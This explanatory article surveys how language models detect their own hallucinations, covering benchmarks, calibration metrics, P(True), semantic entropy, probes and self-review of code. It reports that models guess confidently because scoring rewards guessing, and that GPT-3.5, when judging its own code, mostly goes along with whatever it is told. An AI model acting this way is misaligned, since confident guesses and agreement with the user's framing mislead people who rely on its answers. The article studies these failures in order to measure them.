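# How language models check their own output for hallucinations in code, free text and factual claims

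## What does it mean for a language model to detect its own hallucination?

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Their output reads fluently even when it is wrong, so readers can't tell from the style that a date, a court case or a function name is made up. Researchers call output a hallucination when it is presented as correct but is false, is unsupported by its source, or refers to something that does not exist.

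Checking all of a model's output by hand would cancel much of the benefit of using the model. One alternative is a self-check, which is any procedure where the model that produced the output also supplies a judgement, or some measurable signal, of whether the output is right. For example, a coding assistant might reread its own function and report a bug, or a script might ask a chatbot the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree.

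### What an output can conflict with

The word "hallucination" has never had one settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) explain that early research on text generation used it for text unfaithful to a given source, while later work also used it for false claims about the world and conflicts with the user's instructions. These are separate errors because the first is checked against the source, the second against facts about the world, and the third against the instructions.

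In the simplest case, the output conflicts with the world, as when a model gives the wrong birthday for a real person. An output can also conflict with a source the model was given, for instance by saying that a trial ran at three hospitals when the document mentions two. Even if there was a third hospital, the claim is an error in a summary of that document. A conflict with the request may involve no outside facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A sister model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

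The definition includes the words "presented as correct" because a model that answers "I don't know" is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but found that most don't. Of the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should make this separation, and four had done so in their own work. The distinction affects how to interpret a detection score, because a detector that mostly flags answers already marked "I'm not sure" adds little for the reader. When Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published detection methods on two models, the methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confidently wrong ones.

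They also divide confident errors into two types by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, and checking whether any version brings out the right answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model could produce the fact but failed to. If none does, they call it a confabulation. The label depends on which rephrasings were tried, so another rephrasing can change it from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

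### Errors in code, text and claims

Code is usually considered wrong if it fails its tests, or if it will not run because it imports a package or calls a function that does not exist. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define code hallucination as output that is well formed as code but behaves incorrectly, cannot execute or does not match what the user intended. They concede that hallucinations are hard to tell from ordinary bugs, and suggest that only hallucinations involve confident but unfounded generation. The distinction has limited use for someone building a checker, because a failed test looks the same either way. A program can also pass every test and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried.

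Free text, unlike code, has no test suite. A summary, or an answer based on supplied documents, is judged by whether the source supports its statements. If two of a passage's thirty statements lack support, a single label for the whole passage doesn't show which two. Checkers therefore often split the passage into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one fact.

A false factual claim is an error regardless of which documents the model had. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title with a different year, and none got either right. Nothing in the answers shows that they are wrong, so a reader has to look up the dissertation to find out.

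One piece of code can contain all three kinds of conflict. It conflicts with the world if it uses an invented package, with a source if it makes a call that contradicts the supplied documentation, and with the request if it returns the mean when the user wanted the median.

### Detecting, correcting and looking things up

Detecting an error means producing a verdict (an explicit yes or no on the output) or a score, while correcting it means producing a better output. A model may have good reason to doubt a birthday it has just given but no way to find the right one. Kim and colleagues' results fit this, since methods for repairing answers worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, where the missing fact probably has to come from outside the model. Unlike detection alone, correction also risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Self-refinement, a loop in which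 the model criticises its output and then revises it, combines detection and correction, so a gain or loss in the final answers does not by itself show which step was responsible.

The other distinction is what the checker can use. An unaided self-check uses only the model, with no search, program execution or database. An external check tests the output against something outside the model, such as a test run, a package registry or a retrieved document. Many working systems combine the two. If a model writes tests for its own program and a computer runs them, the run is external, but the model chose what to test and may have built the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. A model can also misread the right page after a search engine returns it.

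### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a large text corpus. They compare this with an easier-looking job: given a string of text, say whether it is valid or an error, where half the examples are training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job if one reads its probabilities as votes, counting a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous strings. The two error rates are then linked:

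$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of strings that it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability that the model assigns to strings above the threshold differs from their true share, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is close to zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least about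 20% of them wrong.

The inequality means that a model that classifies poorly must make errors in what it writes, but a model could also make such errors while classifying well. An unaided self-check relies on this possibility, since it can help only when the model can recognise an error it has produced.

Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is the better policy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Hallucination is still not inevitable. A system that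 answered from a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although few people would find it useful as an assistant.

### How common hallucination is now

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The company, an independent tester, keeps it up to date as new models appear. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) designed the questions to measure what a model can recall, so the models answer without search or documents. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, with abstentions counting as zero.

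The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has a less obvious definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the remaining questions, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

For the best models, the hallucination rate is much higher than the share of all responses that are incorrect. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the hard questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because those 12 points are divided by the 21% of responses that were not correct (the published inputs are rounded). Google's Gemini 4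 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The rate means little without the accuracy beside it, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.

The hallucination rate can also rise while the answers stay about as useful. On the benchmark's first version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. Correct answers also rose by about two points, so the net scores were level.

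News reports often misstate the hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which would be true only if it had answered nothing correctly. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from deeplearning.ai, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%. The right denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly. Developers' own figures can also be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Neither figure can be compared with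 the ones above without the definition and the test set.

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score has risen from 13 soon after launch to 67 now. These two scores are not strictly comparable because the October 2026 revision replaced part of the question set. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored about 2 points lower on average after the change, so easier questions do not explain the rise. The benchmark still tests only recall of hard facts without tools, so it does not measure how often a model writes a faulty program or misreports a document.

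### Measuring a checker

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong. A checker rejects 24 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, which here is 54 plus 24 out of 100, or 78%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that accepted every output without examining it would reach 60%. If only 5 outputs in 100 were wrong, that checker would reach 95%.

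The share of errors caught, which papers usually call recall, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects, 6 out of 60, or 10%. These two belong together, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Precision starts from the rejections and counts how many were deserved: 24 out of 30, or 80%. It falls when errors become rarer, even if the checker behaves exactly as before. (Some papers treat "right" as the thing to be found, and then precision means the share of accepted outputs that are right, here 54 out of 70, or 77%.)

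Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right outputs accepted, here 90%, and the share of wrong outputs rejected, here 60%, which gives 75%. Accepting everything, rejecting everything or tossing a coin scores 50%, whatever the mix of right and wrong outputs.

Many self-checks give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUROC evaluates the score without one, by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

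AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in that example would leave it at 0.83 even though the stated confidence would change. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. A checker can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If it assigned 60% confidence to each of the 100 outputs above, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate right outputs from wrong ones.

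In selective answering, the system answers when such a confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. In the worked example, withholding the 30 rejected outputs leaves 70, of which 16 are wrong. This lowers the error rate among delivered answers from 40% to 23%, but it also withholds 6 correct answers.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the test instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer that has probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5, which matches the AA-Omniscience net score, 3 points at t = 0.75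 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Under ordinary grading, which deducts nothing for mistakes, the checker lowers the total for the 100 outputs from 60 points to 54 by removing 30 of them. With a deduction of 1 point per mistake, it raises the total from 20 to 38, and with a deduction of 3 points, from −60 to 6. With a deduction of 9 points, it raises the total from −300 to −90, which is still worse than declining to answer at all.

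## What signals can a model give about whether its answer is right?

Selective answering needs a score for every answer. This score can come from the probabilities the model computes while it writes, from asking the model about its answer, from repeating the question and comparing the replies, or from the model's internal activations. The checks for code, text and claims all build on these signals, which differ considerably in how much computation and access to the model's internals they require.

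### Likelihood

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The likelihood of an answer combines the probabilities of its tokens. Because a product of many probabilities is a very small number, researchers usually add logarithms instead, and either keep the sum or divide it by the number of tokens:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j)$$

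Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(t_j) is the probability of the j-th token given the question and the tokens before it.

An answer can be scored by the sum or the average of its tokens' log probabilities (natural logs here). The sum favours short answers, because every extra token lowers it. The average can favour long ones, because the end of a familiar phrase is easy to predict from its beginning. Suppose one candidate answer has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has five tokens, the first with probability 0.3 and the rest with 0.9. The short answer has the higher sum (−1.39 against −1.63), but the long one has the higher average (−0.33 against −0.69). In a multiple-choice test, either score, s, can be converted to a confidence by dividing e^s for the chosen option by the total of e^s over all the options. With just these two options, the short answer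 gets a confidence of 0.56 under the sum, and the long one gets 0.59 under the average.

Likelihood requires no extra computation, since the model has already calculated the probabilities. But it measures the probability of a particular wording rather than of the fact being stated. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so each one looks doubtful.

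### P(True)

A more direct approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced the standard version in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The checker reads the probability the model assigns to each option at the point where its reply would begin. The probability of "True" is called P(True).

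Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. If ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the logits for "True" and "False", then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_T-\ell_F)}}$$

The probability of "True" depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1.5 in favour of "True" gives about 0.82, no gap gives 0.5, and a gap of 1.5 the other way gives about 0.18. Kadavath and colleagues use the logits of the option labels, while some later work uses those of the words "True" and "False" themselves, but the arithmetic is the same.

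"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths problems and short Python programs. Answers with a P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. Without solved examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, although the gain was smaller for code and long maths solutions than for short answers.

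Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size had more trouble sorting their own answers into right and wrong than sorting those of smaller models. A plausible reason is that a model has already rated its own answers highly enough to write them, so its mistakes tend to be ones it can barely tell from correct answers.

Most of these experiments used models straight from pretraining. One model that was further trained on human ratings, as chatbots are, looked badly calibrated. Dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The same correction would reduce the gap of 1.5 above to 0.6 and lower P(True) from 0.82 to 0.65. It would not change the order of the answers, so the AUROC would stay the same.

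### Confidence stated in words

A user can ask a model how sure it is of its answer. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that asks for the model's best guesses and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 for each. An answer's score is the probability the model gives it, or zero if the answer is not on the list. For example, if the model has answered "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital and then lists "Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.3", its answer scores 0.3.

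Asking a model to state its confidence takes one call and requires access only to its text output. But the number is generated like any other text, and it need not match the model's token probabilities or its actual rate of success. On six tasks with 300 questions each, the AUROC of GPT-3.5's stated confidence ranged from 0.53 on HANS, a set of tricky logical inferences, to 0.83 on judging whether film reviews were positive.

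Models newer than GPT-3.5 can still give answers that contradict their statements about what they know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version.

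Li and colleagues argue that models are overconfident in their wrong answers partly because the usual checks never make them consider any others. In their method, the model first writes a justification for every candidate answer. It then reads all the justifications together and assigns probabilities to the answers, once in the original order and once in reverse, and the method averages the two results. In one case, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 0.7 to the wrong way of mending a torn shirt, but this fell to 0.45 after it wrote an argument for the other option.

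The AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.699 on HANS and from 0.694 to 0.835 on a test of common-sense questions. When Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with ordinary step-by-step reasoning towards an answer, the HANS figure fell to 0.537, so the gain came from arguing for the alternatives and not just from writing more. For open questions, which have no list of options, they took one candidate answer from GPT-3.5 and another from a different model, and the AUROC rose only from 0.618 to 0.623.

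### Agreement among samples

A consistency check samples several answers to the same question, on the assumption that a model's answers will vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. The simplest score is the share of sampled answers that match the one being tested. If 24 of 30 samples match, the score is 0.8.

Counting matches works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but sentences can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers before measuring their spread. They sample ten answers at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers join the same cluster if each implies the other. Finally they compute the entropy over the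 clusters:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

In the full version, p_c is the total probability of the answers in cluster c, rescaled so that the probabilities of all clusters add up to 1. A simpler version uses the share of samples in the cluster as p_c. It needs only the text of the answers and performed about as well.

Suppose ten samples split 8/1/1, with eight answers that mean the same thing and two odd ones out. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

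$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$$

A 4/3/3 split gives

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. The score describes the question more than any one answer. In the 8/1/1 case, it stays at 0.64 even if the system delivers one of the two outlying answers, whose simple share of matches would be only 0.1.

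The clustering step can wrongly separate compatible answers. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these replies in separate clusters because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, and it therefore flagged a correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) with solved examples in the prompt and 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

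Farquhar and colleagues try to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gives the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes doesn't. Kim and colleagues use the word "confabulation" differently, and would probably class this example as a semantic illusion because the model can produce the right answer. Semantic entropy does not help detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

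For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. A model turned each claim into six questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They scored each claim by averaging the entropy over its questions. This method beat both P(True) and directly asking whether the claim was likely to be true, but it required 18 new answers per claim. SelfCheckGPT, another method for longer text, compares whole sampled passages.

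### Agreement across rewordings

Random sampling tests whether a model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question several times. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether the answer changes when the question is reworded. They call their method "self-detection", a term that Li and colleagues use for self-checks in general.

The model writes ten paraphrases of the question and answers each one with randomness switched off. It then identifies which answers agree, and the checker computes the share that match the original answer and the entropy of the clusters of agreeing answers (the printed entropy formula lacks the minus sign). When asked in two ways who wrote the lyrics of an Indian patriotic song, ChatGPT named two different people, both wrong. For maths problems, Zhao and colleagues changed only the names of the people, and for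 multiple-choice questions only the order of the options, because a freer paraphrase could alter the answer.

When token probabilities are available, the method also uses the likelihood of the question itself. The two open models tested, Vicuna and Llama 2, tended to assign lower probability to the wording of questions they went on to answer wrongly.

On ChatGPT and GPT-4, the method detected errors better than agreement among ten random samples did in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was for ChatGPT on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school-science questions, where the method scored 41 and sample agreement scored 14. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they aren't comparable with AUROC. Random scores got 11. "Rewording" on ARC meant shuffling the options, so some of the gain may come from catching answers that depended on an option's position in the list.

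### Probes

The remaining signal skips the model's words altogether. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts whether the answer is right. To build one, researchers collect questions with known answers, let the model respond, and record the hidden state and the outcome each time. They then fit a weight for every number in the list. In the common form called logistic regression, the prediction is

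$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. After fitting, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but it needs labelled examples and may be unreliable on questions unlike them. Farquhar and colleagues fitted such probes to the last hidden state and got an average AUROC of 0.687, about the same as P(True).

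Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a predictor similar to a probe. It estimates from the question alone the probability that the model will answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output on whether those answers were correct. Unlike a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a fixed model, this method also adjusted the whole model. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Supplying a relevant document can also raise P(IK). For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

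A score like this might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right, and B showed the reverse pattern. So the score contains a small amount of information specific to the model.

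### Cost and access

| Signal | Extra work for one answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One short call | Token probabilities, or many repeated calls |
| Stated confidence | One call | Text only |
| Justifying every candidate | N + 2 calls for N candidates | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only in the counting version |
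| Agreement across rewordings | Ten paraphrases, ten answers, plus comparisons | Text only, unless the question's likelihood is included |
| Probe | One small calculation, after training on labelled answers | Hidden states |

When only a model's text output is available, asking the True-or-False question many times and counting the replies can substitute for P(True). Li and colleagues did this 30 times per answer with GPT-3.5 and got AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.80. Comparing answers by meaning can also require many checks. If each new answer is compared in both directions with one member of every existing cluster, ten answers that all differ require up to 90 checks, although a small model can do them.

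Zhao and colleagues calculated that, at the prices of the time, an open question to GPT-4 cost about 0.24 cents with likelihood as the signal, 4.6 cents with sampling and 9.2 cents with rewording. Prices have changed since, but the ratios follow from the number of calls each method makes.

### Whether the extra call is worth making

A model already computes likelihood as it generates an answer, so a second call is only worthwhile if it does better than likelihood. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* on five small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model picked the option with the highest average likelihood and then judged that choice through P(True). The table compares the AUROC of P(True) with those of the two likelihood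 scores.

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, P(True) | ARC, sum | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
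| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, P(True) looks worth using instead of average likelihood. For Qwen-7B, it raises the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.29 to 0.37. On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC rises only from 0.593 to 0.667, and the AUROC falls for three of the five models. TinyLlama's 0.363 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its wrong answers usually had a higher P(True) than its right ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.637, but knowing to reverse them would require a set of labelled answers.

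Much of the apparent gain on ARC comes from a weak baseline. Its AUROC of 0.555 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, so almost any informative signal would beat it. P(True) beats average likelihood in six of ten comparisons, but it beats the sum in only three, all on ARC. On TruthfulQA, the sum beats P(True) for every model and doesn't need a second call. Li and colleagues used a similarly weak baseline, GPT-3.5's average token probability, which scored 0.32, 0.56 and 0.43 on three tasks.

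The comparison with the sum isn't quite like for like, because the sum chooses its own answers, which sometimes differ. However, someone running a system uses a method's answers and confidence scores together, and needs to know how many questions the system can answer at a tolerable error rate. If at most 10% of the delivered answers may be wrong, Qwen-7B can answer 46% of the ARC questions using P(True), 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, it can answer 0.3% using P(True) and 12% using the sum, so the improvement in AUROC there was of no practical use at that error rate.

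P(True) also ranked answers better than it estimated their chances of being correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Qwen-7B on ARC, it was 0.24 with P(True) and about 0.16 with either form of likelihood. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Phalod changed only the opening sentence, to present the task as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. P(True) had performed worse than average likelihood did, and with the new wording it performed slightly better.

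Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning more easily than a misconception it has learned, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. The poor results for TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model also call for some caution, because both models got only about 28% of the ARC questions right. That is close to the score expected from guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to check their answers against.

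### Model size and the quality of the signal

In Phalod's results, P(True) improved from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B, and Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same trend within their own model family. Across families, size is a poor guide to how well a model can judge its own answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models wrote free answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the academic test MMLU and medical entrance exams. The study scored nine confidence signals for each model, including P(True), both forms of likelihood, and methods that sample four answers and let the model choose among them.

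Smaller models were generally less accurate, but their AUROCs were not generally lower. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1 had a best accuracy of 45% and a best AUROC of 0.67, compared with 22% and 0.74 for Ministral. On TruthfulQA, however, Ministral's best AUROC was 0.62, while every other model reached at least 0.69. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of nine methods, picked after seeing the results, and no method was best throughout.

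How well P(True) does by comparison again depends a good deal on the likelihood baseline. P(True) beat average likelihood for four of the five models on both TruthfulQA and MMLU, but for none on the medical questions. When models wrote free-form answers, the average was a stronger baseline than the sum in 12 of 15 cases, whereas in Phalod's multiple-choice tests the sum was usually stronger. Anyone choosing a baseline would have to test both the average and the sum on their own kind of question.

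For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, P(True) was at chance on all three sets (0.50 to 0.51), while likelihood reached 0.63 to 0.74. OpenAI trained this model to write out its reasoning before answering, as DeepSeek did with the model that failed in Phalod's tests. Reading a probability off the answer token may work poorly for such models, but neither study tested this. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers of all five models, including its own, so some of the labels may be wrong.

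Kapikiran and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list of sampled answers and treated the probability of that option as a sign of doubt. This raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and Ministral. Kadavath and colleagues had found that replacing a real option with this phrase hurt both accuracy and calibration, because their models chose it too rarely. Kapikiran and colleagues avoided that problem by never letting the model select it.

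A small model with a good AUROC can still be of little use by itself if most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.74 allows. With Ministral's best-ranked method on the medical questions, 19 answers in 100 are right, so the threshold would accept about 11 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With GPT-4.1 at its best on TruthfulQA, 74 in 100 are right, so the same threshold would accept about 44 right answers and 6 or 7 wrong ones.

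## Can a model judge its own code by reading it?

A model can check a program without running it by reading the task and the code, then judging whether the code does what the task asks. This is useful when no tests exist, or when running the code would be slow or unsafe. But the model has to work out what the program would do from the text alone, and a program can fail even when every line looks right.

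### A bug that reads as correct

The Python function below should find a number in a sorted list without duplicates, or return the position where the number belongs if it is missing. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote this faulty search in an experiment from *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

```python
def search_insert(nums, target):
    low, high = 0, len(nums) - 1
    while low <= high:
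        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if nums[mid] == target:
            return mid
        elif nums[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid
    return low
```

The last assignment should be `high = mid - 1`. The faulty line looks familiar because many correct versions of this search use it with `while low < high`. The function above finds every number in the list and returns the right position for a number larger than all of them. For any other missing number, it usually loops forever. With the list `[1, 3, 5]` and a target of 2, `low` and `high` both equal 1 after two passes, and every later pass sets `high` to 1 again.

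*Fight Fire with Fire* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts for this kind of check. The direct prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the code correctly implements the description. To answer it correctly here, a model would have to connect the loop condition with an assignment seven lines below it, and a model that answers immediately can't write out a trace first.

The guiding question includes a claim that the code is wrong. The model should reply "Yes" with an explanation if the claim is true, and "No" otherwise. A model could reach the right verdict here for a bad reason, such as that the function doesn't sort its input.

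The third prompt asks for a test report. The code isn't run, so the model makes up the test cases and predicts what the program would return. To find the fault, it would have to pick a number that is below the largest element but not in the list, follow the loop for three passes and see that nothing changes. If it tried only numbers in the list, it would report no fault.

Proposing a fix is even harder. Changing the loop condition to `low < high` would stop the infinite loop, but the function would then return 2 instead of 3 for a target of 6.

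### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write functions, complete security-sensitive code and repair buggy programs, then judge each result. They labeled the functions using tests. For the completions, they used a vulnerability scanner and had three developers check its findings. For the repairs, they used tests and reviews by the same developers. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 57% of the functions, 73% of the completions and 70% of the repairs.

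When asked directly, GPT-3.5 wrongly reported success in 39%, 25% and 28% of cases. These are percentages of all outputs, including correct ones, so they understate how often the check failed on wrong outputs. GPT-3.5 missed about nine in ten of its wrong outputs, and it caught no more than 17% of them on any of the 22 data sets. It labelled 47 of 48 completed programs as safe, although 13 had a vulnerability.

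With the guiding question, GPT-3.5 caught another 25% of the wrong functions but still missed 67%. It missed 23% of vulnerabilities and 59% of failed repairs. It also rejected many more correct programs. On MBXP-Python, a set of 974 short problems, it rejected 38% of its wrong programs and 35% of its right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. It flagged 10 of the 13 vulnerable completions, but also 31 of the 35 safe ones.

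Much of this effect seems to come from the model agreeing with whatever it is told. On the Python problems in HumanEval, a common benchmark of 164 short tasks, GPT-3.5 rejected 51 of its programs when told they were wrong and 2 when told the same programs were correct. Neutral rewording of the direct question changed the results much less.

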